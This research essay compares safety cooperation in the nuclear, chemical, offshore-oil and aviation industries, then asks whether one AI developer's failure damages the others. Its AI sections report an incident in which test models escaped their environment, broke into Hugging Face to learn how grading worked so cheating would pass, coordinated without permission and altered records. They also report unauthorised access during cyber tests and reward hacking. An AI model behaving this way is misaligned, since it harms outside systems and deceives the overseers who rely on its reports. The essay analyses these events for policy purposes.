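The utilities had little to lose by sharing because most were still local monopolies in 1979. A utility lost no sales by teaching another to run its reactor better, and it would have gained none from the other's accident. Sharing was therefore worthwhile even if an accident elsewhere would harm a utility only moderately.

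Since the late 1990s many reactors have sold their power in competitive wholesale markets, but INPO says every company licensed to run a commercial reactor has remained a member throughout. This suggests that sharing can survive some competition once it is well established. Reactor owners compete less directly than most firms, though, because a reactor normally runs at full power whatever its rivals do. It can't produce more to supply a failed plant's customers, although its owner may get a higher price.

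Getting new companies to cooperate will be harder. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO. Each startup has its own reactor design and competes for investors and customers, so startups may have more to lose from inspections by rivals than the utilities did in 1979. At least one, TerraPower, has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

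American reactors have become more reliable since 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives self-regulation much of the credit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit. The NRC's stricter rules could also explain some of the improvement. Nobody can compare members with non-members, because every utility joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of chemical plants, mention this problem for concentrated industries in general.

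The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be an impartial inspector when its budget comes from the industry. Ellis, a former head of INPO, counts independence from its members among the five reasons it works. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member utilities. INPO membership also did not prevent a serious near miss at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

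### Chemicals

Bhopal led to two efforts to share safety knowledge. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety, where engineers from member companies write guidelines on preventing explosions and toxic leaks. Anybody can buy the guidelines, including companies that contributed nothing. This free-riding does little harm because most of the material describes general methods, such as how to search a plant design for hazards, and reveals little about how a company makes its products.

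The broader effort was Responsible Care, a code of conduct from Canada that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in October 1989. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters from emergency planning to the transport of chemicals (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Every member had to adopt the codes. The association also held workshops on good practice and thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could identify lagging ones and pressure them.

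The codes specified what a company should work on but not what it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions of no particular size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never done so for breaking the codes.

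The chemical industry wanted both to improve its collective reputation and to hold off regulation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. According to Lenox, the industry's trade association also said it wanted to avoid costly regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Michael Givel, who used the association's formerly confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to prevent new rules.

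Responsible Care did not prevent a law on chemical accidents, if that was the companies' aim. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that the association was drafting the program at around the time Congress was debating the clean air law it passed in 1990. The accident-prevention section of that law required much the same things as Responsible Care. The industry may even have made the law easier to write by showing that companies could do them.

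The kinds of companies that joined also suggest why they did so. King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known. They measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Such companies lose most when the industry's reputation suffers. But members also tended to pollute more than other companies of similar size in the same line of business, which suggests that some joined to improve their image.

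Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data to test two explanations for why companies kept Responsible Care going. They might have wanted benefits that only members received, or to preserve a programme that helped the whole industry. The evidence favoured the second. This fits the finding that Responsible Care reduced the harm members' accidents did to other firms, whether or not those firms belonged.

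### Did members of Responsible Care improve?

King and Lenox compared toxic emissions at 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. About a third of the plants belonged to members. They used each plant's size and line of business to estimate how much pollution to expect from it, giving more weight to the more dangerous chemicals. They then checked whether members' emissions fell faster than those of other companies.

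The chemical industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, but members of Responsible Care, its self-regulation program, seem to have improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, but that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left the program after 1990.

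A company that finds pollution hard to reduce might join Responsible Care to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking at the pressures on a company's other plants. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, and its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, where the New Jersey regulators have no power. If the programme works, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall.

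They found no reduction in data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. By some estimates, membership increased the toxicity of a plant's air pollution, relative to its size, by 7% to 9%. The version they published in 2013 covers more plants and puts the increase in toxic pollution from membership at 15.9%. Plants in that sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress.

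The method assumes that cleaner techniques don't spread between a company's plants. That seems doubtful, since a company would presumably use what it learned in New Jersey at its other plants. But if techniques did spread, the Louisiana plant would become cleaner for reasons unrelated to the programme, and the estimates would make Responsible Care look better than it was. An error in this assumption would therefore not explain why members did worse.

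The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents, estimating that membership prevented about 3 a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same starting point. The larger estimate assumes that pressure on a company over pollution doesn't also make it more careful about accidents. If it does, the smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth, but even a reduction of that size would have saved an estimated $180 million a year.

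Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to cut emissions because accidents did more damage to the industry's reputation. An explosion makes the news, while a plant's emissions appear in a government database that few people read. A company also has a stronger private interest in preventing an explosion, which may destroy its plant and kill its workers. The programme therefore seems to have worked best where members already had private reasons to improve.

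Stronger penalties might have improved the results on pollution. Lenox describes his 2003 study with Jennifer Nash of four trade association programmes, which covered more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract the more polluting firms, and another the cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a record of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that the expulsions deterred polluters from joining.

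Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in 2002. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped improve the programme. The pollution data end in 2001, so they can't show whether certification worked.

### Offshore oil

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The US government suspended deepwater drilling, so BP's competitors lost work too. Few of them could have gained much from the damage to BP's reputation, because oil sells at a world price and a company that loses one customer can sell its oil to another.

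The oil industry already shared technical standards through the American Petroleum Institute (API), its main lobbying group, and the government had adopted many of them as regulations. But industry officials told the oil spill commission that these standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could easily meet. API had also resisted a rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system, and had opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

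After the disaster, four of the five largest oil companies committed $1 billion to a new non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company, and BP later said it would join. They designed its equipment to capture up to 100,000 barrels of oil a day from a damaged well up to 10,000 feet below the surface. Any operator in the Gulf could join or pay for access. Smaller companies worried about the price, and many were interested in a cheaper system from Helix, a contractor that had helped contain the Macondo spill.

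This cooperation differed from INPO's. The equipment limits the damage from a blowout but doesn't make a careless driller less likely to have one. Sharing it also reveals little about how each company drills. Splitting the cost can explain much of the arrangement, since no company would want to pay $1 billion alone for equipment it might never use.

The companies also needed to persuade the government to let them drill again. They announced the venture in July 2010, during the suspension, and later that year the regulator began asking operators to show that they could contain a deepwater blowout. The equipment helped them meet this requirement, so the venture helped them comply with regulation as much as avoid it. Congress was also considering raising the $75 million limit on a company's liability for spill damages, perhaps to $10 billion. The commission attributes the failure of that effort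 to fears that smaller operators couldn't afford the insurance, not to the new equipment.

The oil industry had made similar promises after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, when it pledged large sums for research into cleaning up spills, partly through another non-profit. The commission says that companies soon forgot those commitments, and it feared that they could neglect the Marine Well Containment Company too.

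The commission thought the industry needed something like INPO as well, but it doubted that oil companies could simply copy the nuclear model. Nuclear inspectors visit a limited number of fixed sites with a few known designs, whereas drilling rigs move, work in different kinds of rock and use technology that keeps changing. The industry includes global oil companies, small producers and specialist contractors, which have less in common than the nuclear utilities did. Companies also feared that they would be accused of breaking antitrust law and that inspectors from rival firms would learn their commercial secrets. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "Safety is not proprietary", but it may be hard to share knowledge of how to drill safely in deep water without also sharing knowledge of how to drill there.

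Some of these obstacles are less serious than they look. The nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island, with each utility operating in isolation. The American government owns the offshore oil, so it could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also compares the two industries but acknowledges significant differences between them. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, credit INPO's monitoring and incentives but warn that some of its methods may not suit another industry.

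The commission insisted that any new institute be independent of API, because the public wouldn't trust a safety body controlled by a lobbying group. But in 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside API. Its members agree to independent audits of their safety management systems, and they pool data on incidents. This is closer to sharing safety knowledge than the containment equipment is. However, the government made safety management systems compulsory in 2010 and issued a rule requiring independent audits in 2013, so it is hard to tell what the Center has achieved by itself.

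### Aviation

In 1996 two airliners crashed after taking off from Miami and New York, killing 340 people. A White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal. The team studied past accidents, worked out which changes would prevent the most deaths, and got its members to adopt them voluntarily.

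As accidents became rarer, airlines had fewer to learn from, so they needed to learn from near misses. Suppose a warning sign appears once in every 500,000 flights. An airline with 250,000 flights a year would see it about once every two years and may dismiss it. Forty such airlines would together see it 20 times a year, which is enough to look for a pattern. In 2007 the FAA and the industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to look for such patterns. Airlines contribute data from their aircraft's recorders and reports from their crews, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the combined data without revealing which airline they came from.

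Legal protection makes it less risky to admit mistakes. The FAA can't use flight data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts. It can also legally withhold voluntary safety reports from the public. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The chemical managers whom Etienne interviewed had only informal assurances from their inspectors, and some didn't trust them.

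Fear of damage to the industry's reputation probably explains aviation's early efforts better than its recent ones. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year, according to the oil spill commission. Boeing couldn't sell many airliners while most potential passengers were afraid to fly. The commission says airlines still know they will all suffer if the public distrusts one of them, but share prices suggest that by the 1980s a single crash did other airlines little harm. Today each airline has a more immediate reason to share safety information, because it learns from the others about dangers that its own flights are too few to reveal.

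The system also does not look like an attempt to avoid regulation, because the FAA helped to build it, takes part in it and can still ground an airline. The FAA estimates that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, though newer aircraft and new regulations account for part of the drop.

Collecting data doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then searched records from roughly the previous three years and found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport. Close cooperation with companies can also weaken a regulator's supervision. The oil spill commission praised the FAA for relying on manufacturers' engineers to approve technical data. Congressional investigators criticised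 that system after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

### Competition, sanctions, regulators and visible failures

The four industries differed in several ways that could affect how much they shared.

| Industry | Competition for customers | Penalties for careless members | Role of the regulator | Visibility of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Very little in 1979 | Poor grades in front of other chief executives, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Could close a plant | High for accidents; INPO inspected for smaller problems |
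| Chemicals, before 2002 | Strong | Expulsion in theory, peer pressure in practice | Enforced the law but not the industry's codes | High for explosions, low for pollution |
| Offshore oil | Little for customers, more for drilling rights | Few before 2010, independent audits later | Weak before 2010, though it controlled access to the oil | High for large spills, low for smaller losses of control |
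| Airlines | Very strong | Mostly left to the regulator | Could ground an airline, but protected voluntary reports | High for crashes, low for near misses without shared data |

With only four cases and so many differences, the table can't show which condition matters most. Comparisons within a single industry are more helpful.

Offshore oil offers the best comparison for judging the effect of regulation. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Britain and Norway already required companies to manage safety systematically, while API was still resisting such a rule in the United States. Weather, equipment and the workforce also differed, but companies' willingness to share knowledge with rivals can't easily explain the gap, since a company working in both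 places could have brought its own methods from the North Sea to the Gulf.

Peer pressure alone did not fix the problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The utility and its peers knew about them, and the utility had every opportunity to get help, but it changed only when the NRC ordered it to. Chemical companies had no comparable backing for their codes, and their programme did least where the public was least likely to notice a failure.

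Competition seems to matter less than one might expect. Airlines compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, but they share near-miss data because passengers don't use it to choose an airline and because each airline learns something in return. Oil companies hardly compete for customers at all, yet they hesitate to let rivals' inspectors see their drilling technology, which helps them reach oil that other companies can't.

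## Does one AI developer's failure damage the others?

In experiments, people readily hold one AI system's failure against other AI systems. It is less clear that rival developers lose business as a result. The best real-world test so far came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Polls over the next few months showed widespread distrust of AI companies, but too much else happened in that time to tell how much the break-in contributed. Customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could also switch to its competitors.

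### Do people judge all AI systems by one?

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in all, on how people react when a government algorithm fails. In each of the first three, participants read a news story about mistakes in benefit payments or fraud checks. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistakes, and half that a person had. They rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes elsewhere, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

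Participants thought the second algorithm more likely to fail than the second person. In a nationally representative American sample of 300, the average ratings were 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person. The gap was modest, at about 0.35 standard deviations in all three experiments, including one with 202 people who had trained or worked in technology. If we picked at random one participant who had read about the algorithm and one who had read about the person, the first would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

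This seems to happen because people think algorithms are much alike. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that the algorithms had very little in common and came from different contractors, the average rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the rating for a person. The gap also disappeared when a human official made the final decision. Knowing more about AI made no difference.

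Everybody in these experiments read about a failure, so the experiments can't show how much the failure itself lowered people's opinion of the second algorithm. Some participants may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes all along.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) avoided this problem by including a story in which nothing went wrong. In the study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to excuse its late work, and in the other it installed ordinary software in the normal way. Participants then rated, again on a seven-point scale, how likely that assistant and such assistants in general were to behave immorally.

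The bad behaviour worsened the rating of the guilty chatbot from 2.63 to 4.53, and that of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. The change for the group was therefore more than 60% as large as the change for the culprit. The rating of human assistants as a group also worsened, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. One badly behaved AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but a badly behaved human had no such effect on their opinion of humans.

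Participants in both studies gave their ratings right after reading a short story, so the effect may fade. They also judged AI systems, not the companies that make them. Someone who thinks all AI is risky may still prefer one developer's product to another's. Longoni and colleagues did find that people who read about a failed algorithm were less willing to apply for benefits that an algorithm would calculate. But most customers of an AI developer can switch to a competitor, which people claiming government benefits can't do.

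### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked by an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own models, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

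For five days, the public could know that an AI had attacked a company but not which developer had built it. If spillover harm comes from not knowing who is to blame, as in Tirole's theory, suspicion should have fallen on every developer during those days and then settled on OpenAI. If people took the attack as a sign of what any advanced model might do, suspicion of the other developers should have continued after OpenAI was named. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with daily polls about each developer, but not with a single poll taken weeks later.

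Other firms soon wanted to know more. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of a competing startup, Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted details "so we can learn from it". Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said the entire industry needed to prepare for more such incidents, and considered it essential to the industry's success to understand this one deeply. These demands are consistent with concern about collective reputation, but a competitor would want the details anyway, because they could help it avoid the same accident and their publication would keep attention on OpenAI.

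OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he hoped the incident could "bring together the industry because everyone's interests are very aligned", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. He was talking about defence against cyberattacks, where the remark is plausible because all developers need secure computers. It is less plausible for sales, where the two companies' interests are opposed if a bank cancels its contract with OpenAI and signs one with Google.

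Brockman told journalists that the incident was "indicative of just the moment that we're in" (Forlini, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The remark also suited OpenAI, since a firm that has failed would rather people blamed the technology. OpenAI warned in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other developers' models would soon have comparable abilities. This may well be true, but OpenAI had the same reason to say it.

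### What OpenAI published

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that OpenAI had asked to investigate, published 91 pages of their own the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

In its first announcement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. METR and Redwood later found that the models already had a way to produce answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The models had also tampered with records of what they had done. A competitor that relied on the July account might have guarded its test answers more closely without checking whether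 its own models were hiding their cheating.

Some of what OpenAI disclosed was unflattering. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that wanted only to reassure people would have preferred to leave that out. OpenAI did leave out the exact instructions it had given the models, and Forlini found its report less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July.

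However, OpenAI's openness is weak evidence that developers will disclose their failures voluntarily. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it too, and by 23 July members of Congress had cited it in a bill. A developer whose models misbehaved only on its own computers would face much less pressure to tell anyone.

### Did the public lose trust in every developer?

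Several polls from the following months show that Americans and Britons distrusted AI companies. CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted technology leaders to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, and roughly the same share distrusted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). More than three-quarters distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the developer best known for emphasising safety.

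If young people had blamed OpenAI alone for the break-in, Altman would probably have scored worst. The result fits better with the idea that AI developers share a reputation, but Amodei may have scored badly for other reasons, such as some respondents not knowing who he was.

According to the August headline of Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026), people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself. This matters because the experiments measured only opinions of AI systems. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that three in five people in Britain said they were not fans of the AI giants. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular, and those industries still have many customers.

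None of these results compares opinion just before the incident with opinion just after it. The longest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, which found that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Some of that rise may have happened after 16 July 2026, but we can't determine how much from a five-year change.

Later polls are even harder to interpret. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance that AI would cause human extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. In *AI's four colliding crises*, Pandey (2026) describes a collapse of trust by November and lists the Hugging Face break-in as the first in a wave of safety revelations. She also blames anger about data centres,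 doubts about whether AI spending will pay off, and scandals among executives. Someone who distrusted AI companies in October could have had any of these in mind.

The September resignation could have caused spillover harm, since the researcher worked for one developer and criticised several. It differs from an accident because an insider who says that every leading developer is reckless damages them all directly, without the public having to generalise from one to the rest.

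### Did customers move to OpenAI's rivals?

Share prices offer little evidence of whether one AI developer's failure damages the others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close competitors, were both still private companies in July 2026, so an event study of a failure at one could include neither. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising. Suppose developing AI models accounts for 10% of a listed company's value, and a rival's failure cuts the value of that business by 5%. The company's shares would fall by 0.5%, which ordinary daily price movements could easily hide.

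Prices from later in the year reflect other news. Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use, lost almost a quarter of its value in the weeks before mid-November, after a scandal over its chief executive. Pandey reports that Anthropic's expected value at its stock market launch was about $600 billion lower than investors had envisioned a few months earlier. She attributes this to doubts about returns on AI spending, not to the events of July.

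Investors seem to judge the two companies together on some matters. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, predicted that bad news in either company's prospectus would immediately affect the other. But that prediction was about profit margins, and investors may compare two companies' finances without taking a security failure at one as strong evidence about the other's security.

Sales could show whether customers switched, but Anthropic already expected rapid growth before the break-in. It expected revenue to rise from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the second, which ended before the incident. By early June it was already leading OpenAI, largely because it had concentrated on business customers early, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Further growth after July would therefore not prove that it had won customers because of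 the incident.

Other events affected the same customers that summer. The US government had effectively kept Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June over security concerns, so some customers may have left Anthropic and then come back. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, while the attack was under way. Businesses were also becoming more careful about cost. Brockman said in July that customers now cared about price and had not three months earlier.

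Growing demand can also hide spillover harm. Suppose a developer expects its annual revenue to double from $10 billion to $20 billion, but another developer's failure makes some businesses postpone their plans, and revenue reaches only $19 billion. The failure has cost the developer $1 billion in revenue, even though its revenue grew by 90%.

Such a loss could hurt a developer badly because many of its costs are fixed. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and equipment, and that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If the developer in the example had fixed costs of $18 billion, losing $1 billion of revenue would halve its profit.

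But rivals' gain from customers who switch could be large too, because only a few companies make the most capable models. If the developer that failed had $30 billion in revenue and lost 10% of it equally to three rivals, each would gain $1 billion, exactly offsetting the loss in the example. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. This makes it easier for them to move to a competitor after a scare, or to stop using AI for a task altogether. Their choice probably depends on how much they rely on AI. A company whose programmers use it all day is likely to look for another supplier, while one that is still experimenting may wait.

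### Selling safety

Anthropic should have gained most from OpenAI's failure. Former OpenAI employees founded it, and its willingness to talk about the dangers of AI has helped set it apart. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the company's brand. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that being seen as different could help Anthropic, since people stopped generalising from one algorithm to another once they believed the two had little in common.

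Leading developers' models have a good deal in common. OpenAI attributes the incident partly to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in ways its developers didn't intend, and describes this as a general problem in current frontier models. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model obtained administrator access and looked at somebody's personal information.

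Anthropic said it had found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If that is right, they differed in an important way from OpenAI's agents, which had altered records to conceal their cheating. But a customer who read only the headlines, and not both companies' reports, would miss this difference and learn only that both developers' models had broken into other people's computers.

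A reputation for safety is also hard to maintain in a competitive market. The researcher who resigned in September had joined Anthropic because of its reputation. According to the website The State of AI, he said safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic warns investors that its models may improve faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them.

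A developer can also lose customers by standing apart from its rivals. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

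For these reasons, a developer known for safety could probably gain more customers from a rival's failure than its competitors could, but it has no reliable protection from spillover harm. Whether the gain outweighs the harm may depend on the kind of failure. A leak of customers' files caused by one company's carelessness would send business to a rival with a better record. A model that escaped its developer's control would be worse for that rival, because its own models might do the same. If the harm were large enough, every developer could have trouble with insurance, as businesses associated with chemicals did after Bhopal. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

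### Who counts as the group?

The participants in Manoli and colleagues' second experiment blamed AIs in general. If the public does the same after a real failure, the blame will fall on every AI developer and on companies such as Replit, which sells software built on AI. Buyers may group companies more narrowly, for example by country. The Volkswagen scandal mostly harmed German carmakers, and an American developer's failure might similarly send customers to a Chinese one.

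Something like that happened during the July attack. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American model, but the model's safeguards against hacking made it useless for this. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which is open-weight, meaning anybody can download it and run it on their own computers. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models and was potentially much cheaper to use. An American developer therefore can't assume that customers who leave a domestic rival will come to it.

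Security experts told Axios that open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, would be able to carry out a similar attack within months. If an American hospital then suffered one, patients might not care where the model came from. Brockman seemed to share this view when journalists asked about a possible US ban on Chinese models. He said the issue was about a model's safety and uses, "not really about who creates it".

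Leading developers would then have a reputational reason to help open-weight developers with safety, even those in China. But the help might achieve little, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and the developer can't recall or update downloaded copies. In the earlier inequality, the spillover harm from a disaster (s) could be very large while the reduction in risk from sharing (Δp) stayed small. Developers worried about that kind of attack might protect their reputation better by warning the likely victims than by sharing safety knowledge with the model's developer.

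## Do AI developers cooperate on safety to hold off regulation?

AI developers have made their most visible safety promises under government pressure. Most of those promises have been voluntary, as one would expect if developers wanted to hold off regulation. But in 2026 the heads of the leading developers asked for binding rules, and Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's. The wish to hold off regulation explains developers' agreements with the White House better than it explains their own proposals.

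### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about managing risks with one another and with governments. The White House published the promises in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, where it also announced that it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. A week later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023).

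The timing fits a wish to hold off regulation, but the promises didn't prevent binding rules. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the companies had cooperated only to avoid federal rules, they could have wound down the Forum then, but they kept it going. This is only mild evidence against the motive, because several states were still writing AI laws.

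The government had also asked for the commitments, so they show only that developers will accept a voluntary programme, not that developers devised one to avoid a law.

### What developers proposed in 2026

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order that invited developers to give national security agencies access to models with strong hacking abilities up to 30 days before release. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

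Later that month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much more. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the model, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If testers found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Anthropic published a draft legislative proposal at the same time and said it would support it with substantial funding.

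Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a milder plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and the federal securities regulator oversees. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

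Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but he also praised Hassabis's plan. So did Elon Musk and the heads of several other technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis described his talks with the administration as very positive and hoped the proposed body could start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

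More proposals came after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. On 12 September Amodei called for developers to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Altman and Musk quickly agreed. Amodei also said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

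Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The talks had begun before Amodei's appeal, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

By late September, the three companies intended instead to set up the body by themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the body would write standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies were considering well-known candidates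 for chief executive but had not published any enforcement powers for the body.

American law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, so it doesn't depend on their goodwill. A private Standards Authority that copied FINRA's funding but lacked its legal force would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme before 2002.

### The White House accord

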